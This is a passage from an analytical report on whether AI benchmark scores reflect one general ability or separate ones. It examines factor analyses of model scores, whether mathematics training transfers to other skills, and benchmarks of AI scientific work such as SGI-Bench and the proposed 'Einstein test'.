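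The evidence for this split is very weak. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among the newest models. But the newest group had only four models, too few for the usual check of whether a component is larger than those in randomly shuffled data. GPQA, which is supposed to be at the reasoning end, wasn't one of the four benchmarks. In every larger group of models that Krakauer checked, a second component was no larger than chance would produce.

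Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores and correlated what was left. MATH and GPQA still correlated positively, at 0.59, while GSM8K and GPQA correlated at −0.80. Krakauer interprets the negative correlations as trade-offs, in which models gain one skill at the expense of another. But the method produces negative correlations even without trade-offs. Because the five weights are nearly equal, removing the first component is much like subtracting each model's average from its scores. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative. With five equally variable tests, the correlations between the remaining scores will average −0.25 regardless of the models, and Krakauer's averaged −0.24.

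The pairs that remain positively correlated could still be informative. The correlation between MATH and GPQA suggests that hard science questions have something in common with hard mathematics. However, that correlation was 0.92 among seven models from the year to March 2024, but only 0.13 among seven from the following six months.

An earlier study by Burnell and colleagues, which Zhu summarises, found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The ADeLe Team identify these factors as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, which would separate reasoning from something close to fluency. The models were much weaker than today's, and some probably still differed in how well they handled language.

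Epoch AI found a second component, which it called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. This component doesn't separate knowledge from reasoning. Tasks that involve operating a computer or working in a simulated company have positive weights, while understanding video (−0.35) and FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26) have negative ones.

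The component is only borderline statistically significant. If it is real, it counts against using advanced mathematics as a stand-in for everything else, because models that were unusually good at computer work for their general level tended to be unusually poor at the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI's explanation is that Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer work, and that this didn't also make its models exceptional at mathematics.

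### Whether MMLU separates knowledge from reasoning

Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed about 14 million answers that 1,000 openly available models gave to the thousands of questions in the MMLU benchmark. They conclude that the overall score mainly reflects how well a model retrieves facts, not how well it reasons.

They split MMLU's questions into the 3,153 that its designers classed as science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and the 10,889 on all other subjects. Their statistical model gave each AI system a separate ability for each part. The two abilities correlated at 0.965. This was reliably below 1, and two abilities predicted hidden answers better than one did, so the parts don't measure exactly the same thing. But the two abilities share about 93% of their variance, so an AI system's results in subjects such as law and history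 predict its results in physics and mathematics very well.

This doesn't prove that knowledge and reasoning are almost identical in language models. Paquin and Jain point out that college biology, a STEM subject, takes a lot of recall, while formal logic, which is outside STEM, takes chains of inference. If the STEM and non-STEM parts both mix knowledge with reasoning, their scores will correlate closely even if knowledge and reasoning themselves don't.

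Paquin and Jain therefore also tried to use each question's wording to measure how much reasoning it needs. They scored features such as the longest chain of logical steps, the rarity of the words and the number of named people, places and organisations. Together these explained less than 4% of the differences in difficulty. A neural network given the whole question and the possible answers explained only about 13%. Most of what makes an MMLU question hard for a model isn't visible in the text, so this method can't reliably sort the questions into knowledge and reasoning. The number of names was the only feature whose effect clearly differed between STEM and other questions, making STEM questions harder but having no effect on the rest.

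Paquin and Jain also found that the 50 models with the best overall scores included 92% of the top 50 in non-STEM subjects, but only 78% of the top 50 in STEM. This is weak evidence that the overall score favours knowledge, because STEM has fewer than a third as many questions, and rankings based on fewer questions are noisier. The overall top 50 would miss about 14% of the top 50 on a random set of MMLU questions the same size as STEM, compared with 22% for STEM itself, and that difference could be due to chance. When Paquin and Jain drew whole subjects at random instead of single questions, the overall top 50 also missed 22%.

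Earlier work they cite supports their conclusion better. It found that asking models to reason step by step didn't improve MMLU scores and sometimes lowered them, but helped a great deal on MMLU-Pro. If working through a problem doesn't help, the problem probably doesn't need much reasoning. So MMLU may be mostly a knowledge test after all, but its questions aren't varied enough to show how much the two abilities can differ.

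A minority of models, such as Qwen2-72B, did considerably better on STEM than their other scores would suggest. Paquin and Jain associate these exceptions with training for reasoning. A correlation across 1,000 models can be very high even if a few have unusual profiles.

### Putting people on the same scale

Knowledge and reasoning are much easier to tell apart when people take the tests as well as models. Most people find visual puzzles such as ARC easy but do no better than chance on GPQA, while many language models do well on GPQA and badly on ARC, so a single scale can't represent both patterns.

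In September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab extended Epoch AI's approach from one ability to four. The researchers included nine groups of people, ranging from average members of the public to committees of experts, alongside the AI systems. The expected score of test-taker $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$g_b + (1 - g_b)\,\sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\,\theta_{mk} - d_b\right).$$

Here $\theta_{mk}$ is test-taker $m$'s level of ability $k$, $a_{bk}$ is how much benchmark $b$ depends on that ability, $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $g_b$ is the score from guessing. The function $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses. Because the formula adds the abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named each ability after the benchmarks that depended on it most.

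| Ability | Benchmarks that depend on it most | Best AI systems compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and other visual puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, and specialist questions in chemistry and biology | Above every group, including committees of experts |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks in software and freelance work | About level with skilled generalists |
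| Legacy question answering | Older reading and common-sense tests | Unknown, because no leading model has taken them |

In this analysis, scientific reasoning didn't form a separate dimension. FrontierMath, which needs long derivations, fell on the same dimension as multiple-choice chemistry questions. Every model since 2023 scored above the human groups on that dimension, including models that couldn't have carried out a research project. The researchers warn that scores on it mostly reflect recall across a whole field rather than the practice of science. On one set of chemistry questions, for example, people with PhDs in the subject scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. Chemists know their own specialty in depth, but the questions come from all over the field.

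The exact results depend on a good deal of guesswork, because the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, or about six per test-taker. With so little data, repeated runs of the analysis found different sets of abilities. To get a consistent answer, the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the one before. All ten final runs then found the same four abilities, but four of those runs placed the groups of people differently. In those four runs, the best AI systems were still below the average person in fluid intelligence.

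The evidence for more than one ability is stronger than the evidence for these particular four. Four abilities predicted held-out scores far better than one did, and nearly all of that improvement remained when the researchers dropped both assumptions. So when the comparison includes people, a high science score poorly predicts performance on unfamiliar puzzles.

Haznitrama and colleagues found a hint of the same split among AI systems alone. They gave ten models a version of the pattern puzzles in Raven's matrices. When the puzzles were shown as pictures, scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks, but with so few models, this result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The same picture-puzzle scores correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, though only six models had taken both tests.

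The models may also have had trouble seeing the puzzles rather than reasoning about them. They generally did better when the researchers presented similar puzzles as text, while people did much better with pictures. Some models described shapes that weren't in the pictures.

### When every model improves at once

Almost all of these correlations compare older models with newer ones, and newer models are better at nearly everything. Two skills can therefore correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated. For example, height and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren of different ages because both increase with age.

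Krakauer's figures show how large this effect could be. Release date alone accounts for 72% of the variance in GPQA Diamond scores and 47% of the variance in GSM8K scores. If the rest of the variation in the two benchmarks were completely unrelated, they would still correlate at

$$\sqrt{0.72 \times 0.47} \approx 0.58.$$

To remove the effect, Krakauer calculated how far each model scored above or below what was expected for its release date. All ten pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively, at 0.71 on average, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. A model that scores higher than expected on one benchmark therefore tends to do so on the others. Zhu made a similar adjustment and found that the main factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the true change could be anything from a small rise to a fall of 33 percentage points.

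These adjustments don't account for size, which can differ enormously between models released in the same week. Kearns argues that the general factor in models' scores is largely a proxy for size. Zhu reports that the average correlation in Kearns's data fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after an adjustment for size. Adjusting for time can also remove too much. If models have become more generally intelligent over time, the adjustment removes some of the differences in intelligence that researchers want to measure.

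Correlations also can't reveal an ability that every model has or that every model lacks. The ADeLe Team point out that such an ability explains none of the differences between the models' scores, so it can't appear as a factor. Models now all use language fluently, so fluency can't appear as a factor, however essential it may be to everything they do. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both lacked the ability to store long-term memories. A set of models could share a serious gap like this and still produce a very strong general factor.

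The ADeLe Team instead chose 18 abilities in advance, including attention, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of different sciences, and rated how much of each ability a question demands. They then compared these demands with a model's record to predict which new questions it would get right. A question that GPT-4o got right had an 85% chance of being rated more likely to be answered correctly than one it got wrong, even on kinds of task that weren't in the data used to make the predictions. This approach can describe an ability that every model lacks, but somebody has to choose the list, as Hendrycks and colleagues chose their ten abilities.

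Correlations alone can't show why the scores go together. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability affects performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and the companies with the most money and skill improve all these abilities at once.

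Benchmark scores may rise together because the tasks draw on a shared ability, or because companies train their models on many subjects at once. Which explanation is right matters a great deal for judging AI models by their scientific reasoning. If the tasks share an ability, training a model only on mathematics would also improve its legal work and travel planning; otherwise, it would improve only its mathematics. The correlations could look the same in both cases, because real companies train their models on all three subjects together.

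Epoch AI regards its Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's work on coding doesn't seem to have produced equally strong mathematics. It also notes that developers invest heavily in specialised training data, which would be less necessary if improvements spread easily. But developers might do this even if the deep explanation were correct, if practice in one industry also improved performance in others.

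One way to tell the explanations apart would be to test whether scores on an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for correlate with the rest. Epoch AI thinks this is worth trying, but outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on. A more direct test is to train a model on one kind of task and measure how its other abilities change.

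## Whether training on mathematics improves other abilities

If rigorous reasoning is the core of general ability, making a model better at mathematics should also make it better at planning, programming and reading contracts. Researchers can test this by training a copy of a model on only mathematics and comparing it with the original on other tasks. The results also help to decide whether those correlations come from a shared ability, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" explanation, or from broad investment, which it calls the "contingent" one.

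People who practise one skill rarely get better at unrelated ones. Training language models on mathematics often improves their programming and some other kinds of reasoning, but its effects on other abilities are small or unpredictable. Some of the largest reported gains probably come from models learning to answer in the format a test requires.

### Two ways to train a model on mathematics

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to copy worked solutions:

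1. A stronger model, the teacher, writes solutions to thousands of problems.
2. The researchers discard solutions with wrong final answers.
3. The student model reads each remaining solution and predicts every next token (a word or part of a word).
4. Training adjusts the student so that the teacher's tokens become more likely.

Reinforcement learning uses only the problems and their answers. Suppose ten treeks weigh the same as three squigs plus a goolee, and a squig weighs the same as two treeks plus a goolee. How many treeks balance one squig? The model writes several solutions of its own, often 16. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if it ends in the correct answer, three, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more likely.

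A model that copies solutions also picks up the teacher's style, whether or not it suits other tasks. Reinforcement learning usually changes a model less, because it strengthens things the model already writes. But it can't teach a model much from problems the model never solves. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

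A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, the chance is only 1.6%, and it learns nothing from most rounds of training on that problem.

### A controlled comparison

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first tested more than 20 existing models that were good at mathematics. In the detailed results, all nine models trained on worked solutions had got worse at tasks that need little reasoning, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning had improved on these tasks. However, all six had started as base models, which have only learned to predict text. Seven of the nine trained on worked solutions had already learned to follow instructions, so they had less room to improve and could more easily get worse.

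For a fairer comparison, Huan and colleagues trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy on a larger model's long worked solutions and another with reinforcement learning. The table gives the copies' scores on 12 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Base model | Copied solutions | Reinforcement learning | Relative gain from reinforcement learning |
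|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 | 328% |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 | 309% |
| MATH 500 | Competition mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad mathematics | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 | 21% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 35% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 | 37% |
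| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 | 511% |
| HeadQA | Healthcare exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 | 7% |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 | 182% |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 | 9% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 | 1% |
| HaluEval | Spotting false statements | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 | 14% |

Huan and colleagues treat the first four benchmarks as mathematics, the next four as other reasoning and the last four as non-reasoning. They summarise the results with a Transferability Index. For a group $g$ containing $n_g$ benchmarks, the mean relative gain is

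$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{b \in g}\frac{R_b^{\text{trained}} - R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}},$$

where $R_b$ is a score on benchmark $b$. The index for a group is its mean gain as a percentage of the gain in mathematics:

$$\text{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}.$$

After reinforcement learning, the mean relative gain was about 176% in mathematics and 52% on the non-reasoning tasks, so

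$$\text{TI}_{\text{non}} = 100 \times \frac{0.516}{1.759} \approx 29.$$

The index of 29 is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because almost nine-tenths of the non-reasoning gain comes from CoQA. The base model scored only 10.0 on CoQA, so a rise of 18 points counts as a gain of 182%. Without CoQA, the index falls to about 5.

The index for other reasoning has the same problem. It is about 84, but only 15 without ACPBench, which accounts for 87% of the gain. Science and programming scores still improve substantially, by 15 and 11 points.

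The index can also make a less damaged model look worse. Huan and colleagues trained another copy on shorter worked solutions, without the teacher's long reasoning. Its non-reasoning scores fell by 45% on average, compared with 65% for the copy in the table. But its index was −250, compared with −41, because the formula divides by the gain in mathematics and this copy had gained much less.

Copying solutions clearly did more harm than reinforcement learning, but the model may not have lost knowledge. HaluEval questions call for a yes or no, so guessing would score far higher than 2.3. The model had probably stopped answering in the required form. Huan and colleagues also asked the models for a resignation email and compared the trained models' word choices with the base model's. Copying solutions had changed the ranking of 158 tokens, compared with only 14 for reinforcement learning. The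 158 included many uses of "Wait" and "Hmm", which are common when a model works through a problem.

### The same training on a different model

In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues at Berkeley trained two models on mathematics problems from the same collection (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*). One was Qwen3-14B again, and the other was Gemma-3-12B, a Google model already trained to follow instructions. The table shows the scores before and after reinforcement learning.

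| Benchmark | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| CoQA | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| HaluEval | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

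Outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight of 14 benchmarks and Gemma on only four. Their scores often moved in opposite directions, so the effects depend on the model as well as on the training. Gemma also gained much less in mathematics, so it had less improvement to transfer.

The Qwen results cast doubt on the Transferability Index. The base model scored 54.3 on ACPBench here but 10.7 in the earlier study, so most of the large planning gain in that study probably came from how the researchers ran the test or how the model worded its answers. Applying the index to the new scores, with another mathematics benchmark in place of OlympiadBench, gives about 125 for non-reasoning tasks, but slightly below zero if CoQA is excluded.

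An example from the tool-use test shows how mathematics training can harm other abilities. When asked for five facts about axolotls, the original Qwen model correctly made one request to a fact-finding tool. The model trained on mathematics made the same request, but failed because it then invented further exchanges and repeated the request.

### Long solutions and short ones

*Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares five ways of teaching mathematics to models. Its results suggest that some of what transfers is a tendency to think for longer. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on short solutions raised its score on school word problems from 41% to 72%, but lowered its scores on six of eight general reasoning benchmarks. Further pretraining on ordinary mathematical text, in which a model predicts the next token,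 improved one model's scores on six of the eight benchmarks and another's on four.

Training on long solutions had a very different effect. LIMO, a 32-billion-parameter model, was trained on only 817 mathematics problems, whose solutions included checking and correcting mistakes. It improved on all six general reasoning tests in that comparison. Its score on logic-grid puzzles, such as working out who lives in which house from a list of clues, rose from 26% to 45%. Its answers to another set of logic questions grew from about 400 tokens to 2,300.

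Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4o shorten the solutions in the training set of a similar model, s1.1. Training on the same problems with shorter solutions lowered the score on the logic-grid puzzles from 37% to 21%, below the original model's 26%. LIMO's 817 problems are also far too few to teach a model much new mathematics or logic. More likely, the original model could already solve many of the harder problems when it checked its work, and the examples taught it to check more often.

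The habit can still be valuable, since a person who starts checking their work makes fewer mistakes in several subjects. But it helps only where longer reasoning is useful. Huan and colleagues also tested LIMO and found gains on other reasoning tasks but a slight loss on non-reasoning ones.

### From mathematics to law and medicine

Programming resembles mathematics in that solutions follow exact rules. Law and medicine are a harder test of whether mathematical training helps elsewhere, because they require more background knowledge and judgement. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models before and after reinforcement learning. Those trained on mathematics, programming or both gained an average of 11 percentage points in mathematics and 6 in programming, but lost an average of 0.3 in law, finance, medicine and fact-checking.

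They then trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from one area. The copy trained on mathematics improved at mathematics and programming but got worse at knowledge-heavy tasks. The copy trained on knowledge-heavy questions improved at mathematics but got worse at the kind of questions it had trained on. As models grew, their gains in the subjects they had trained on increased more than their gains in other subjects.

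Some of the knowledge scores are suspiciously low, however. One model scored 3.3% on a set of medical questions before its training in finance and 1.3% afterwards, although guessing at random between yes, no and maybe would score about 33%. These scores are poor evidence about medical knowledge, but the study's finding about mathematics and programming doesn't depend on them.

### Training on science, logic and puzzles

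Training on other subjects can also improve mathematics. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 problems each from mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. In the logic problems, each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the task is to work out which. The table shows percentage scores after reinforcement learning.

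| Training data | Mathematics | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 40 | about 10 | about 21 | about 2 |
| Mathematics | 66 | 20 | 30 | 6 |
| Science | 63 | 37 | 26 | 4 |
| Logic | 61 | 22 | 98 | 6 |
| Puzzles | 58 | 29 | 33 | 29 |

Every kind of training raised the mathematics score by 18 to 26 points, but the model became good at logic only by training on logic. Mathematics training raised the logic score by just 9 points.

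The evidence for the apparent transfer from mathematics to science is weak. The model started at about 10% on GPQA, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Mathematics training raised its score to 20%, which is still worse than guessing, and the gain could easily have come from giving more answers in the right form. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its GPQA score fell from 38% to 25%. When they reversed the order, it ended at 41%.

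Other studies found that a model's mathematics improves easily with training on other material. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, further trained a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles alone. The share of very hard mathematics problems it could solve, given many attempts, rose from 16% to 36%. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a teacher model corrected a student model's own solutions. Working on programming or science questions generally improved the student's mathematics, and the choice of teacher mattered more than the subject of the questions.

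Yang and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data, the text it was first trained on, included a lot of mathematics but few logic puzzles. Almost any training in reasoning could then bring out mathematical skill the model already had. This is consistent with *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, which reports that subjects that are rare in pretraining data, such as abstract logic, benefit little from training in other subjects.

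Since many kinds of training improve mathematics, a higher mathematics score is a fairly sensitive sign that something about a model's reasoning has improved, but it doesn't show what. Two models each gained about 20 points in mathematics, but one did almost perfectly on logic and the other did poorly.

### What a model needs before reasoning training

The effect of reasoning training may also depend on what a model learned earlier. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this by training models with only 100 million parameters from scratch, so that the researchers knew everything in the training data. The data consisted of artificial arithmetic stories, which could have the same calculations but different settings, such as animals in zoos or teachers in schools.

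In one experiment, researchers trained models on many problems of all difficulties in a familiar setting, but only very simple ones in an unfamiliar setting. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models equally on both settings. After this, the models still failed to carry their reasoning over to the unfamiliar setting if it had made up 0.1% or less of the original training data, but if it had made up 1%, they succeeded even on problems with 20 calculations.

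The difficulty of the practice problems also mattered. Models first trained on problems with two to ten calculations gained most from practising on problems with 11 to 14. They could then solve some longer problems that they had almost never solved before, even in 128 attempts. Practice on much harder problems helped less because the models rarely found a correct solution to learn from.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that being able to do each step of a task may not be enough to complete it. Three small models could reliably carry out each operation but never combined them into a complete solution. Reinforcement learning failed to improve the models because there were no correct solutions to reward. It worked well after training on a modest number of examples that showed how to combine the operations.

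A model may not need broad knowledge to benefit from reasoning training. Zhang and colleagues' models had almost no knowledge beyond their arithmetic stories. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used models with no human language, only a vocabulary of 81 tokens for writing chess moves. The models had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters. The researchers trained them on records of human games, then taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and finally trained them on chess puzzles through reinforcement learning.

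This practice improved the chess models' success on a first attempt in every run, even for small models. Models that had read more games improved faster and did better afterwards. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter model that had read mathematical text. Reasoning training therefore seems to need earlier experience of the subject rather than broad knowledge. But the chess models, like Deep Blue, could only play chess.

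Ordinary language models have to get that experience from enormous amounts of text. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters needed a trillion tokens before they began to do even the simplest two-step reasoning without writing out the steps. An example would be naming the birthplace of a book's author from the title alone. The paper concludes that brief later training can't easily supply such skills, and recommends mixing reasoning examples into the training data from an early stage.

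This may partly explain why knowledge and reasoning scores rise together across language models. The same pretraining text supplies both facts and the basic skills that reinforcement learning later strengthens. A model that reasons well in many sciences was probably pretrained on a very wide range of text, even though the reasoning training didn't give it that breadth.

### New abilities or existing ones

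Many of the gains may come from making existing abilities more reliable. Researchers check this by giving the original model many attempts at each problem. If it eventually solves the same problems as the trained model, training may only have made correct solutions more common. Cheng and colleagues ran this test on Qwen, and the table shows the share of problems it solved at least once, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

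| Test | One attempt | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH 500 | 73% → 87% | 98% → 97% |
| AIME 2024 | 16% → 33% | 90% → 83% |
| AIME 2025 | 12% → 24% | 77% → 83% |
| BoxNet, a planning task | 4% → 10% | 34% → 51% |

On MATH 500 and AIME 2024, the original model solved slightly more problems than the trained one when it had enough attempts. On BoxNet, which requires planning how to move coloured boxes to their targets, training increased the number of problems the model could solve at all. The AIME differences are too small to show much, since each is only two questions out of 30. More attempts also give a model more chances to guess a short numerical answer.

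Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods the models used. Across 16 attempts at a problem, the average number of different methods fell from 3.2 to 2.7 after training. Yet about 13% of the trained model's solutions used a method that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts. Some of these methods may have been new to the model, but the original model might have used others if given more attempts.

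In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, training mostly strengthened moves that the model already favoured on easy puzzles. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, but it also strengthened some wrong moves. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning adds most when the problems are just beyond what a model can already do.

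Even if training on mathematics mainly brings out existing abilities, a failure to transfer shows that a model can become much better at using its mathematical skill without improving at other tasks. Successful transfer is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned a useful habit, such as checking its work, rather than improved an ability that mathematics shares with other subjects.

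Contamination is another possible problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody outside the companies knows exactly what is in most models' pretraining data. If Qwen's data included some of the test problems, further training could have helped it recall their solutions, which would exaggerate its gains in mathematics. Experiments with models trained from scratch avoid this problem, but they use artificial tasks that are much simpler than real work.

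The single-subject experiments also used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, which are far weaker than today's best systems. Stronger models might transfer their skills more widely, although the comparison of model sizes in *Breaking Barriers* provides no evidence of this. The tests of transfer were mostly short questions, and none resembled running a project for several weeks.

Finally, nearly all the training rewarded answers that somebody already knew, so these studies tested the effect of practicing deduction rather than discovery. Practice at choosing experiments and revising failed theories might transfer better, because managers and doctors also have to decide what to find out next. But such practice would be much harder to provide, because no program can quickly check those choices.

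## Tests that ask AI to do scientific work

Scientists usually work without a known answer. They decide what to investigate, guess at explanations and design experiments that could prove the guesses wrong. Several research groups have tested AI systems on this kind of work. In late 2025 models were poor at most of it. By the end of 2026 they were good at some parts, mainly those where an experiment or a computer run quickly shows whether an idea works. There is much less evidence on whether they can invent a fundamental theory, because that ability is very hard to test fairly.

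### A benchmark for the whole research cycle

The Shanghai AI Laboratory built SGI-Bench to test its idea of scientific general intelligence. The benchmark has over 1,000 tasks in ten fields, from astronomy and neuroscience to energy and mathematics. More than 100 people with master's degrees or PhDs wrote the tasks, drawing on a list of 125 big open questions from the journal *Science*. The table shows the five types of task described in *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows*. "Dry" experiments take place on a computer, while for "wet" experiments, which belong in a laboratory, the model only writes the instructions.

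| Task | What the model does | Basis of the score | Results in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | Finds and combines information from scientific papers | Exact match with a known answer | 10–20% |
| Idea generation | Proposes a hypothesis and a way to test it | Average of marks for effectiveness, novelty, detail and feasibility | Novel ideas, but often impractical |
| Dry experiment | Writes scientific code | Whether the code passes a set of tests | About 37% for the best model |
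| Wet experiment | Writes a laboratory procedure | Order of the steps and accuracy of the settings | Steps often missing or in the wrong order |
| Experimental reasoning | Interprets images of experiments and data | Multiple choice | Better on causes than on comparisons |

The best system's overall score of about 30 out of 100 is the average of the five. Models have improved a lot in the year since, so the pattern of failures is now more informative than the overall score.

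In deep research, models got up to about 65% of the individual steps right but fewer than 20% of the final answers. These figures are less contradictory than they look. If a question takes four steps and a model has a 65% chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting all four right is

$$0.65^4 \approx 0.18.$$

Real steps aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. But it suggests that the models' main problem was unreliability, and that a moderate improvement would help a lot. At 90% per step, the same model would get 66% of answers right.

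The coding results resemble the earlier contrast between fluency and thought, because a program can run and still be wrong, much as a grammatical sentence can be false. For most models, more than 90% of programs ran without crashing, but even the best model's code passed the tests on only about 37% of the problems.

Another reason the scores are low is that the researchers removed any task that more than half of a group of strong models could solve. Selecting tasks this way would produce low scores however capable the models were, so a score of 30 doesn't mean that models could do 30% of a scientist's work.

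Wrong answer keys can lower scores too. Physicists at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers that AI models had supposedly got wrong on six widely used physics tests. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026), only 12 were real physics errors. The rest came from problems such as mistaken reference answers and ambiguous definitions. After the physicists fixed the questions, leading models' scores rose from as low as 30% to as high as 94%. SGI-Bench wasn't one of the six, and its designers had experts review the tasks. Still, the accuracy of an exact-match score depends on the key, and errors are easier to make in research-level questions than in school ones.

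Idea generation has no answer key. The Shanghai researchers tried to improve it by rewarding a small model, Qwen3-8B, for novelty while it worked on the problems. A program compared each idea with related published work and gave higher rewards to less similar ideas. The website for *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* reports that the novelty score rose from 49 to 62. But an idea can differ from published work because it is bad. A proposal to make batteries last longer by painting them blue would score well on this measure. Novelty is harder to reward automatically if the ideas also have to be good.

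### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis has proposed testing an AI system by training it only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. He called this "a true test of whether we have a full AGI system" on 17 February 2026, according to *Fireside Chat* (2026), a transcript from the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru.

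In other accounts, the cut-off is 1901 and the target is special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time. The transcript supports the 1911 version, although it misprints 1915 as 1950. Zhang (2026) also supports the 1911 version in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"), a Chinese newspaper article based on a September report in *Nature*. Zhang says the proposal was made at that week's AI summit in New Delhi, which Hassabis attended after his talk in Bengaluru.

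The cut-off date affects what the test measures. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, which is the most famous step towards general relativity. A model with a 1911 cut-off could read about both, but it would still have to realise that gravity could be a curvature of space and time, and then find the right equations. A model with a 1901 cut-off would know of puzzling measurements of the speed of light, but none of Einstein's explanations.

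Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have. In the same talk he complained that models could win gold medals in mathematics and still fail simple problems posed in an unusual way. A system that found general relativity might have this fault too, so the test doesn't cover everything in his definition. He could reply that Einstein needed eight years of planning, false starts and corrections, and that a machine would need many abilities to get through such a project alone. That is a good reply if the machine does the whole project, but a much weaker one if it produces the equations in a single answer.

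The judges' hindsight is another problem. Suppose a model produces 10,000 theories of gravity and one of them is Einstein's. Judges today would recognize it immediately, but in 1915 somebody had to work out which theory deserved to be taken seriously. A fair test would make the machine choose its best theory and justify the choice.

Hassabis evidently doesn't rely on this test alone to judge how close AGI is. In New Delhi, he said that AGI was at least five to ten years away, according to a transcript in The Singju Post (2026). By October he expected it within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*), although the attempts at the test that *Nature* had described a month earlier were far from succeeding.

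### Models that have read only old texts

According to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis, which has 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He then described physical phenomena to it to see whether it would arrive at quantum mechanics or relativity.

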